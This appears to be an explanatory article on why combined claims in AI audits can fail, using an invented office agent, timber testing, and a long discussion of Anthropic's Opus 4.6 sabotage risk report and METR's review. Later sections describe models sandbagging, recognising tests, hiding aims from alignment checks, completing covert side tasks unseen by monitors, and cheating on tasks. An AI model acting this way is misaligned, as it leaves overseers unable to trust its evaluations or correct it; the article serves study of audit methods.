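# Claims about several properties in audits that change the AI system they test

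## What a claim about several properties says, and how a test can change the system

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. The auditor runs tests and ends with a claim about how the system behaves. Often that claim joins two or more properties, such as being capable and honest, or accurate and secure. Such a claim is a conjunctive claim, and each single-property claim inside it is a part. A test can change the system, or place it in conditions that will not occur in use, so separate tests of the parts may each give sound results that together fail to support the whole claim.

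This example and its figures are invented. A company has an office agent, a language model connected to its email, calendar, shared drive and expense system. A permissions list names the folders that the agent may open and the actions that need a person's approval. An auditor tests the agent for two weeks and hopes to report in one sentence that "it completes its tasks and stays within its permissions." The agent completes 180 of 200 ordinary office tasks. It stays within its permissions in 190 of another 200 runs, each of which includes a forbidden folder that would make the work easier.

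Those two results can be joined with "and" only if both are about the same system in the same circumstances. Separate tests of whether a system completes its tasks and whether it stays within its permissions do not guarantee that.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states a related principle for chains of inference, in which the conclusion of one study serves as a premise of the next. If Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for the inference C for the purpose at hand, then

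Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Evidence for each of two links is not evidence for the chain they form unless the links match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence bridges the mismatch. A conjunctive claim is not a chain, since neither part has to be a premise of the other, but its parts must match in the same way. Reynolds also points out that a shared noun can easily hide a mismatch. A developer tests "the model", a customer uses "the model", and readers take the common label as proof that the two are the same object.

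### What the auditor is testing

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in breadth. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count as an audit any systematic evaluation of a system, often against predetermined criteria, whether by a company's own staff or a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses its term only for rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and covers a company's practices as well as its products. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, use "audit" for the formal process and "evaluation" for the procedures within it, such as benchmarks. Combining results is a problem under all of these definitions, since each allows an audit to draw on more than one test.

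The office agent is built around a model, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A snapshot is one saved set of weights, and anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly. A variant is a version of the model that someone has altered for testing, for example by training it not to refuse requests. The scaffold is the software around the model that passes it emails, lets it call tools and stores its notes. The test condition consists of the prompt, tools, memory and serving settings used during a test, plus any intervention on the model's internals.

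An audit's result can depend heavily on the test condition. The case study in *ASSERT* (2026) repeated an audit of deception in conversation under several specifications, each of them defensible. Changing the dialogue set-up or the simulated user changed both the reported rate and the ranking of the AI systems. So did changing the judge that scored the transcripts, or how much evidence it needed to count a reply as deceptive. A figure such as 190 out of 200 therefore applies to a particular combination of snapshot, test condition and scoring method. Readers often cannot reconstruct that combination, since Staufer and colleagues found that only some of the 20 evaluation reports they examined on frontier systems gave detailed information on the scaffold.

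### Four ways in which one test affects the evidence on another

| Way | What differs between the tests | Example with the invented office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Memory or weights carry over from one test to the next | During the task test the agent saves a note that the finance folder is off limits, and reads the note during the permission test |
| Change while the test runs | The model notices the test, or the auditor intervenes on its internals | The forbidden folder has an obviously fake name, and the agent avoids it for that reason |
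| Change of object | The tests use different snapshots or variants | The auditor tests tasks on the May version and permissions on the June version |
| Change to later tests | Test items leak, appear in public or enter training data | The auditor publishes the permission scenarios, and the vendor trains the next version on them |

If an agent's weights stay fixed while it runs, any lasting change is probably stored in the memory that the scaffold keeps or in the mailboxes and files that the agent has edited. Some systems also update their weights in use, which makes the problem harder. In the example, a fresh copy of the agent without the saved note might open the finance folder more often than you would expect from the 190 clean runs.

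A change that lasts only while the test runs leaves no trace in the agent, so the auditor will not find it by inspecting the agent afterwards. The best-known example is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that its current input is part of a test. The model may state this in its output, or the recognition may show only in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

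The internal form of evaluation awareness can occur largely without the stated form. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared ordinary user conversations with benchmark questions in six open-weight models. In each model, an internal signal separated the two kinds of prompt better than chance, yet a judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the outputs. Across individual prompts, the signal barely correlated with the judge's score. An auditor who finds no mention of a test in the office agent's transcripts has therefore learned little about whether the agent registered one.

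Auditors can also cause this kind of change on purpose. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a trait. An auditor might steer the office agent away from evaluation awareness to get a more realistic permission figure. However, Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering can degrade a model's overall performance, and that at certain settings Qwen3-32B, one of the six models, returned empty responses. Their prompts came from an honesty benchmark and involved no office work, but an office agent that failed in the same way would score perfectly on permissions, because it would open no forbidden folders, while completing no tasks. If the auditor paired that score with a completion rate from unsteered runs, the conjunctive claim would combine results from two different conditions. The auditor also can't assume that a milder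 intervention will shift the result in a particular direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem found effects on safety-relevant behaviour that differ between models in direction as well as size.

When two tests examine different versions of a system, each test may be sound, but the results describe different things. Heidari and colleagues could test the Olmo3 models at every stage of training, and they gave the stages of Olmo3-32B the same set of honesty prompts. Some awareness of the test showed in 0.9% of outputs from the base model, the version before any later training, and in 6.1% from the final reasoning version. Nearly all of the 6.1% fell in the judge's lowest positive grade, "weak or ambiguous", so the level is modest. Still, a permission result from one stage and a task result from another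 would both be labelled Olmo3-32B, even though the stages can respond differently to the same test.

A vendor can produce a different system without heavily retraining the model. Staufer and colleagues recommend that auditors state in advance which changes would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or changes to system components or the deployment context. For the office agent, a new expense tool would count as a changed component even if the model's weights stayed the same.

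When a test affects later tests, the change begins outside the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, starts from the usual assumption that measuring something does not alter it, then explains that influential benchmarks break this assumption because developers who know the items optimise for them. Keeping the items secret helps only for a while, because a developer who submits many versions against a hidden test set can use the published scores to fit the set without seeing any items.

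Items can also leak during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search the web while answering and find a page containing both the question and its answer. The agent can then copy the answer instead of reasoning its way to it.

Earlier test runs may create some of the pages that later runs find. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well agents search the web. Some shopping sites turn every search query into a permanent page, so agents taking the benchmark slowly add their queries to the indexed web. The post reproduces the words of one agent that correctly worked out that other agents had searched for the same puzzle before it.

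In one well-documented case, this distorted the results only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* records corrections to two BrowseComp scores after an improved check caught answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the multi-agent score, Anthropic re-ran 11 flagged problems with the leaks removed, and the model still solved 8 of them. Such errors can matter more in a small test. If three of the office agent's 200 permission runs depended on leaked items, they could change the figure by 1.5 percentage points.

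### The comparison with destructive testing

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI audits existed. Measuring either the bending strength or the tensile strength of a piece of lumber means breaking it. Steiner and Wesolowsky (1995) explain in *Estimating the Correlation between Destructively Measured Variables Using Proof-Loading* that each piece therefore yields its breaking strength in only one mode, and nobody can measure the correlation between the two strengths directly. Even excellent measurements of bending strength in some pieces and tensile strength in others leave the correlation unknown. It matters because when the strengths rise and fall together, the load that a structure can carry varies more, which makes the structure less reliable.

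Proof-loading is a partial way round. Engineers stress each board only up to a set load, so that the weaker boards break and the survivors can go on to a second load in the other mode. Suppose (the counts are invented) that a bending load breaks 195 of 300 boards, or 65%, that a tension load would break 50% of all boards, and that 21 of the 105 survivors break in tension. Those 21 are 7% of the original boards: strong in bending and weak in tension. Since half of all boards are weak in tension, the remaining 43% must be weak in both. Had the two strengths been independent, the figure would have been 32.5%. In symbols, with n boards, failure rates p_a and p_b for the two loads, and n_a and n_b boards breaking at each step,

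P(weak in both) = p_b − (1 − p_a) · n_b / (n − n_a).

With the further assumption that the strengths follow a joint normal distribution, this probability gives the correlation.

The method has two weak points, and both have counterparts in an AI audit. First, it needs accurate failure rates for the separate loads. In one of Steiner and Wesolowsky's examples, taking p_b to be 0.4 when it was 0.5 made the estimated correlation about 0.19 too low. Their second procedure needs no prior figures because it reverses the order of the loads for some of the boards. Second, both procedures assume that the first load does not damage the boards that survive it. Experiments support this assumption for lumber, except for a few boards only slightly stronger than the load, but there is no such assurance for an agent that wrote notes to itself during the first test.

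Timber researchers can also use measurements that don't break the board. *Estimating a Relationship between Different Destructive Tests on Timber* (Bartlett and Lwin, 1984) uses a board's elasticity, which an engineer can measure alongside either strength, to help relate the two strengths. To learn how repeatable a destructive test is, engineers may use paired samples that they believe are "reasonably similar", as Quality Digest puts it.

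### What exact copies solve

An auditor with a snapshot of an AI system can test identical copies instead of ones that are only reasonably similar. The auditor can copy the weights exactly, restore the same memory, files and mailboxes for each copy, and run the task test on one and the permission test on the other. Neither copy has undergone the other's test, so no lasting change can pass between them. This requires a complete restoration, with separate storage for each copy. If two copies of the weights share one store of notes, they count as a single agent for this purpose, because one test can change the notes used in the other.

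Copying the snapshot does not prevent changes that happen while the test runs. Every copy sees the same fake-looking folder name. If the snapshot tends to react to that name, running 200 copies repeats the distortion, and the larger sample only makes the figure more precise, not more accurate.

Copying also doesn't prevent a change of object. Tests on copies of the May snapshot give evidence about the May snapshot, even if the company installs a different version in June. If one of the tests needs a variant, copying the original does not make the variant any more like it. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo changes to later tests, because the cached web page and the published scenario exist outside the snapshot.

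Resetting an agent before every test run also has a drawback. An office agent that keeps notes for months will drift from its starting state, so the test measures the agent only as it is on its first day of use.

To assess the claim "it completes its tasks and stays within its permissions," the auditor first splits it into its parts and records the snapshot and test condition behind each. The auditor also records whether the claim is about the agent's overall rates or what happens within a single run. The next step is to check whether one part relies on another, and to design tests that can reveal order effects or measure both properties together. The auditor then corrects for evaluation awareness and allows for any changes in the system during or after the test. Only then can the auditor calculate what the results jointly support and decide how much of the claim can go into the report.

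## Splitting the claim and recording what each part was tested on

The claim about the invented office agent can be split at "and" into one part about tasks and one about permissions. The auditor then has to decide what the "and" means, because the sentence can be read in three ways, and the same test results can support one reading but not another.

### Three readings of "A and B"

At system level, the sentence means that the agent completes at least a certain share of its tasks and breaks its permissions in at most a certain share of runs. Separate samples are enough for this reading, since the auditor doesn't have to score the same run for both properties. In the invented example, the auditor can report a completion rate of 90% and a compliance rate of 95%, each with its margin of error, as long as both figures describe the same agent.

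At run level, the sentence means that the agent finishes the job without opening a forbidden folder during the same run. Testing this reading requires runs scored for both outcomes, and the invented audit has none. Nobody checked the access log for the 180 completed tasks, or whether the agent did any useful work in the 190 clean permission runs. The agent may have finished its hardest tasks only by opening forbidden folders. The two separate rates only narrow the joint rate to a range. An employee who gives the agent a single request probably cares most about this reading.

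On the counterfactual reading, the claim is that the agent would have stayed within its permissions in those 180 successful runs even if a forbidden folder had offered a shortcut. Nobody ran that condition, and no one can observe the result for a run that has already happened, just as no one can pull apart a board that has already snapped in bending. The auditor can restore the snapshot, add the folder and repeat the request, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the repeat shows what the snapshot tends to do, not what would have happened in that particular run. The auditor cannot test some conditions at all, such as a year of real use. For those, the auditor needs a bridging test, which measures one property under two conditions to learn how well a result from one applies to the other, and an argument for whatever the test leaves unsettled.

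These readings are easy to confuse because the same wording is used for all of them. An auditor who has two rates writes the sentence about the system as a whole, but an employee reads it as a promise about each request, and a manager reads it as a forecast for next year.

A claim about a single property can also be broader than its test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. In the paper's admittedly subjective scoring, a high result mostly supports the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Such a result gives weaker support to claims about specialised science in general, and very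 little to claims about general reasoning. The paper also distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct such as intelligence, which can't. An auditor who finds a construct in a conjunctive claim ("the agent is efficient and trustworthy") should first replace it with something countable, because otherwise no one can tell which test belongs to which part.

### The five-field record

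For each part, the auditor then writes down what the result is about. Reynolds uses five fields for this. The object is the system under test, and the population is the rule that decides which cases count. The conditions are the circumstances the system ran in, the outcome is what the scorer recorded, and the period is the time span and system version the result covers. Here is the record for the office agent, with every entry invented.

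| Field | Task test | Permission test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | May snapshot in the company's scaffold | May snapshot in the company's scaffold |
| Population | Requests drawn at random from the office's April log | Requests from the auditor, each with a forbidden folder that would make the work easier |
| Conditions | Empty memory, all tools on | Notes left over from the task test, expense tool off |
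| Outcome | A staff member accepts the result without redoing it | The log shows no forbidden folder opened and no unapproved action |
| Period | First week of testing, May version | Second week of testing, May version |

How much a mismatch matters depends on how the claim is read. A system-level claim can draw on different populations if it gives each rate with its own population, as in "the agent completed 90% of ordinary requests and handled 95% of tempting ones within its permissions." A run-level claim requires the auditor to score both outcomes on one set of requests. The leftover notes are a problem on any reading, since one of them may have kept the agent out of the finance folder. The missing expense tool is also a problem on any reading, because without it the agent couldn't have filed expenses, with or without approval. The auditor would have to repeat the permission test with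 an empty memory and the tool switched on.

The population field has to give a rule for membership, because a label such as "office requests" would fit both columns of the table and hide the difference between them.

Often no single party can fill in the whole record. The vendor knows the exact model build and the scoring rules of its own tests, while the company knows which requests it receives and what its staff do with the results. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors who assess components separately also miss how the components affect each other. In their hypothetical example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, and a language model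 writes a crisis response, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Although the example is only an illustration, it's a good reason to list the database and the outside service in the object field along with the model.

### Results that never meet, and results that meet without passing on support

Reynolds's principle applies directly when readers chain the parts of a conjunctive claim, because evidence for each part is not yet evidence for the parts combined. If the company says that the office agent rarely attempts a forbidden action and that staff catch the attempts at the approval step, most readers will multiply the two rates and conclude that almost nothing gets through. That conclusion can fail in two ways.

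In the simpler failure, the results come from tests of different things. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool. Both findings can be true even if the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, leaving a fifth of the reviewed memos defective. The model's test involved no searching, and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones, so multiplying 90% by 99% gives a meaningless number.

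Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of commercial legal research tools. Vendors had advertised these tools as free of hallucination because they retrieve from trusted databases, but the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred what the tools would write from how they were built, without observing their output.

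In the other failure, the results do meet and the inference still goes wrong. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of the defects in those same drafts. All five fields match at the point where the studies join. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. Then

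P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B).

The first study gives P(D | B). The second gives P(Z | D), but the formula uses P(Z | D, B), the chance of a good or bad final memo given both the draft and the system's score. P(Z | D) can replace P(Z | D, B) if the score adds no information about the result of review once the draft's state is known.

Invented counts show how an unsplit claim can mislead. On the same requests, a low-scoring system produces 80 defective drafts, mostly with fake citations, and a high-scoring system produces 20, mostly with missing cases. Reviewers catch 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, or 90% overall. Someone who applied that rate to both systems would expect reviewers to miss 8 defective drafts from the low-scoring system and 2 from the high-scoring one. They actually miss 2 and 8, so the prediction ranks the systems in the wrong order.

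An auditor can find the first failure by comparing records field by field, which is largely clerical work, and repair it with new observations where the results fail to join. Finding the second takes knowledge of the subject, because someone has to suspect that review works differently on different defects. If the original report kept the defect types separate, reanalysing the data may be enough to repair it. The distinction between the two failures depends on how finely the auditor describes the outcome. If the record had listed "missing case" and "fake citation" instead of "defect", the second failure would have shown up as a plain mismatch. Reynolds accepts this and recommends adding such detail wherever a join looks doubtful.

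### The legal-research case

Reynolds applies the whole procedure to an example with made-up results. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario wants to use a research tool built on that model for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how long the reasonable notice period is likely to be. A lawyer will check every memo line by line.

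The firm takes 200 requests of each kind from files that nobody used to develop the tool. Before the tool writes anything, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite, so that the standard doesn't depend on what the tool finds. The tool drafts each memo twice, once under ordinary retrieval and once with similar but irrelevant cases placed near the top of the search results. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't resolve, if a cited passage doesn't support its proposition, or if a required authority is missing.

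The firm also sets its rule in advance. It counts a use as supported if the upper 95% confidence bound on defects after review is below 3% and no unresolvable citations remain. It rejects the use if the lower bound is above 3% or even one unresolvable citation remains. Otherwise, it treats the use as unresolved.

| Request and retrieval | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Status |
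|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |

"The tool is reliable on termination clauses and on reasonable notice" combines two claims, and the one about reasonable notice fails. Pooling the two kinds of request under ordinary retrieval would give a defect rate of 4.75%, far above the actual rate for termination clauses and far below the rate for reasonable notice. The firm tested only the current version of the tool, so the reliability of a later version remains unresolved.

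The supported result doesn't confirm the developer's benchmark either. The firm tested one frozen tool, so the benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why some memos are defective and others aren't. Testing whether the score predicts local defects would require running several systems on the same requests. Reynolds calls the relation between the two studies replacement, because the firm's own evidence makes the benchmark unnecessary for this decision without making it any more valid. In composition, by contrast, one study's conclusion becomes a premise of the next, and in convergence, separate studies bear on the same claim. A report that cites a benchmark "together with local validation" could mean any of these three relations.

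### Whether validity theory already covers this

Specialists in educational testing may find this familiar. In argument-based validity theory, which Kane set out most fully in 2013, the user of a test score lays out the steps from score to conclusion and supports each one. A complete argument of this kind would include the assumptions linking each step to the next.

Reynolds concedes the point and says that the principle is not a gap in Kane's theory. Kane holds that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links form a chain. Reynolds replies that in practice, different organisations produce AI evaluation studies and someone else assembles them afterwards, so the first step is to find out whether they form a chain.

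This is a fair answer, but it makes the record only a checklist for applying an existing theory where people tend to skip a step. Reynolds proposes testing whether it helps by comparing evaluators' decisions with and without an explicit check of the joins, and acknowledges that the framework has not yet been tested this way. Even with the record, an auditor can fill in every field while using a poor scoring standard, or keep narrowing a failed claim until some version passes.

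### When the parts come from different variants

The object field is hardest to fill in correctly for tests of dangerous capabilities. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will decline to help design a pathogen, so its low score may reflect good behaviour rather than a lack of skill. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks that training. Tests of alignment, meaning how the model behaves when it could do otherwise, need the snapshot that people will use. If a report then concludes that the model is "capable of no more than X, and well behaved", the first half describes the variant and the second half describes the release. The variant will help with nearly anything, and nobody has measured the full capability of the release, so there may be no single model with both properties.

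A limit on the variant's skill still applies to the release if removing the refusals did not reduce the variant's ability and later training did not make the release more capable. The auditor can partly check both conditions by giving the two models tasks of similar difficulty that neither refuses. This check assumes that neither model underperforms on purpose.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows how a developer records which version of a model it tested. The two names refer to the same weights with different safeguards, an arrangement Anthropic kept for the 5.2 models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Results in the September card come from the final snapshots unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, but the card is inconsistent about the chemical and biological weapons evaluations.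 The summary of the risk evaluations attributes all of them to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, Anthropic explains that several of the scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known weapons were prone to refusals. Only the automated tests on novel weapons clearly used the final version.

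The difference could affect the conclusions. On one long virology task, the score was 0.81 and the threshold for notable capability was 0.80. The passage reporting that score refers only to "Claude Mythos 5.1", so readers can't tell from it which snapshot was tested.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, citing weak new ideas, poor judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. The red teamers who reported such weaknesses generally used the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in Mythos 5.1 itself but says they may be more pronounced in the snapshot. If so, tests on the snapshot would understate what the released model can do.

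An earlier snapshot can also be stronger than the release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of frontier models, tested an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released. METR's estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times concerned a third model, used internally. thezvi uses that estimate to dispute Anthropic's risk rating for Mythos 5.2, arguing that the internal and released models are reasonably close. The argument depends on that similarity, which needs separate evidence.

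Pooling results from several versions of a model hides which version each result describes. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a description of a check in which Anthropic looked for refusals and deliberate underperformance in 1,000 test transcripts. The transcripts came from four versions: two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. A low overall rate wouldn't rule out a much higher rate in one of the four, so the results would have to be broken down by version before they could support a claim about the released model.

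The system tested may differ from the product even when the test is clearly labelled. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports results for coding and computer-use agents without the additional safeguards that apply in production. It reports skill at running covert influence campaigns for a helpful-only variant. A claim that combined the two results would describe neither a single variant nor the product customers use.

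In July, Anthropic had worded a similar pair of results for Claude Opus 5 more carefully. It reported that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run an influence operation on its own, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. Readers can therefore see which version each result came from. If someone found a way around the refusals, the only remaining protection would be the limit on capability, and only if that limit also held for the fully trained model.

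## Checking whether the parts rely on each other

The five-field record for each part shows what each result describes. The auditor still has to check whether the evidence for one part is meaningful only if another part is true.

In the invented office audit, the parts about tasks and permissions don't rely on each other. If the agent turned out to complete only half its tasks, the 190 clean permission runs would support the permission result just as well. If the auditor added a third part, "the agent cannot alter its access log", the permission result would rely on it, because the auditor counted the clean runs by reading that log. An agent that opened the finance folder and then deleted the entry would have been counted as clean. The reverse doesn't hold, because the agent's ability to edit the log doesn't depend on which folders it opens.

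To find premises like this, the auditor can check, for each pair of parts, whether the evidence for one would still count if the other were false. If the dependencies form a chain, the auditor can establish the first premise separately and work forward, but if they form a circle, there is no part to start from.

### The circle between alignment and capability tests

Audits of the most advanced models often claim both that a model has no harmful aims and that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. The tests behind the two parts of this claim can come to rely on each other in four steps.

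1. An alignment test is informative only if the model can't hide its aims from it. A model that can recognise the test and produce the expected behaviour will pass whatever its aims are.
2. The auditor infers that the model can't do this from capability tests, such as tests of how well it carries out a secret task while a monitor watches.
3. A low score on a capability test shows a lack of ability only if the model isn't sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. As Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.6 system card, a model might do this to avoid the scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring.
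4. The auditor's confidence that the model isn't sandbagging rests partly on the belief that it has no aims that would give it a reason to, and that belief is what the alignment test was supposed to support.

The tests still rule something out. Here is what an auditor would expect to see from four simplified models.

| | Cannot hide its aims | Can hide its aims |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful aims | Clean alignment test, low capability score | Clean alignment test, high capability score |
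| Harmful aims | Failed alignment test | Clean alignment test, low capability score if it sandbags |

A clean alignment test together with a low capability score excludes two of the four cases, leaving the harmless model that can't hide anything and the harmful model that hides everything. Both would produce the same results, so the results can't change their relative odds, and the auditor's conclusion depends on how likely each one was beforehand. Real models fall between these extremes, and one with harmful aims would have to keep up the deception through a great many tests without a slip. That is a good reason to think the harmful model is less likely, but it is also a judgement about what the model is able to do.

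### The four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains a version of this circle. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". Its argument centres on what it calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals, harmful aims that a model would pursue consistently across many situations while trying to hide them.

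| Claim | Main evidence | What the claim relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have such goals | Uneventful use of earlier models, narrow training tasks, difficulty of producing such goals on purpose | Opus 4.6 resembles the earlier models, and those models were not hiding their aims |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, pilot use, outside testing, study of the model's internals | Claim 3, if the lack of evidence is to mean much |
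| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Careless errors, low scores on covert tasks, trials of the audit methods on deliberately misaligned models | The model did not sandbag on the covert tasks |
| 4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long plans, so ambitious harm would be very difficult under existing safeguards | Staff survey, tests with the model's written reasoning monitored or switched off | The model did not sandbag, and the safeguards work |

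Anthropic doesn't think any of the first three claims is enough on its own to rule out such goals, so it relies on all three together. Claim 4 supports a separate argument that Anthropic's safeguards could contain any remaining risk.

The main measurement behind Claim 3 comes from SHADE-Arena, a test that pairs a long ordinary task with a harmful side task and tells the model to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.6 succeeded unnoticed in 18% of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 16% when it worked without written reasoning. With a private scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see, it succeeded in 46%, which Anthropic treats as an approximate upper bound. Anthropic concludes that a model with a real hidden goal and this level of skill would almost certainly be caught. It also tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing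 would miss it, but didn't trust the results because it had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability. Claim 3 therefore has no usable measurement of this ability, which is one of the most important to the claim.

Anthropic then asks whether sandbagging could have distorted the capability results. It considers this unlikely for mathematics and software tasks, because training had pushed the model to do well on similar tasks. Sandbagging is harder to rule out on the sabotage tests, where Anthropic relies on the reasons given under Claim 1.

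This would remove the circularity if Claim 1 did not depend on the alignment assessment at all. Most of it doesn't, but one part does. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 towards traits such as honesty and warmth, and under Claim 1 it cites the alignment assessment as some evidence that this training worked. Claim 1 also relies on the uneventful use of earlier models, but those models might have been hiding something. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle avoid any noticeable misbehaviour for months after release, but finds this very unlikely at current levels of capability because it would expect less careful failures to show up first.

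### What METR accepted and what it questioned

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised version of the report that Anthropic shared on March 3. METR saw the unredacted text and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The review was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic's check led to only one change, which made the wording of a minor point vaguer.

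METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with Claims 1, 2 and 4, but marked Claim 3 "Uncertain" because the evidence as a whole did not strongly support it. Agreeing with Claim 2 means agreeing only that the assessment found no evidence. How reassuring that is depends on whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden the evidence, the question METR left open.

METR's main objection was that models can probably recognise the simulated scenarios as artificial, so clean results are weak evidence until someone measures how often models do this and how it changes their behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour that made it suspect the assessment had missed other problems. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different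 infrastructure and checks for the two models.

This objection affected the final risk ratings. Anthropic had divided sabotage into eight routes to harm and rated how much the model's lack of harmful tendencies reduced the risk of each. It gave that factor its highest rating, "strong", on three routes: quietly doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and manipulating government decisions. METR found significant problems with the reasoning on exactly those three, because it relied on the alignment assessment, and only "mostly" agreed that their risk was low.

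The other major objection concerned the limits of the model's capability. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, so Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey. None of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had created. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* looked at a related argument about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It went further and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

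For Claim 4, METR wanted direct measurements of hidden reasoning from a model under strong pressure to show what it could do. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 sometimes seemed able to evade monitoring when its written reasoning was switched off, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6.

### The search for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts

If Anthropic could show directly that Opus 4.6 had not sandbagged, the capability results would no longer need support from beliefs about the model's aims. The system card reports an attempt to do this, using 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from dangerous-capability tests of four versions of Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered these. A researcher then reviewed Sonnet 4.5's response wherever it had given a sandbagging score above zero, or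 at least 3 out of 10 for anything concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

For any test it had run on a helpful-only model, Anthropic sampled only the helpful-only transcripts. This makes sense if the aim is to check the scores used in the capability assessment. But for those tests, Anthropic searched transcripts from a variant, not from the snapshot that the alignment claim is about.

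A model can sandbag without writing anything about it, so Anthropic also looked for scores that fell during training. Across about 200 tasks, it flagged any where a fairly poor result from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly good result from a later one (the 70th percentile). Eight tasks met this criterion. Two were AI research tasks with scores near the maximum, where models tended to exploit flaws in the scoring. On three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later snapshots refused more often, while the helpful-only snapshot still scored highly. Anthropic attributed the fall on one cybersecurity task to a quirk in shorter contexts. The last two tasks, also about weapons, involved few refusals and had no clear explanation, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

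A falling score can reveal sandbagging that begins partway through training, but not sandbagging that was consistent from the earliest snapshot tested. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging the model never puts into words "could easily go undetected by an assessment like this". It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating the intention, and cites its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), which argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant sabotage risk. The search makes open sandbagging much less likely, but Anthropic still relies on its expectations about how models develop to judge that unstated sandbagging is unlikely.

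### Evidence from outside the circle

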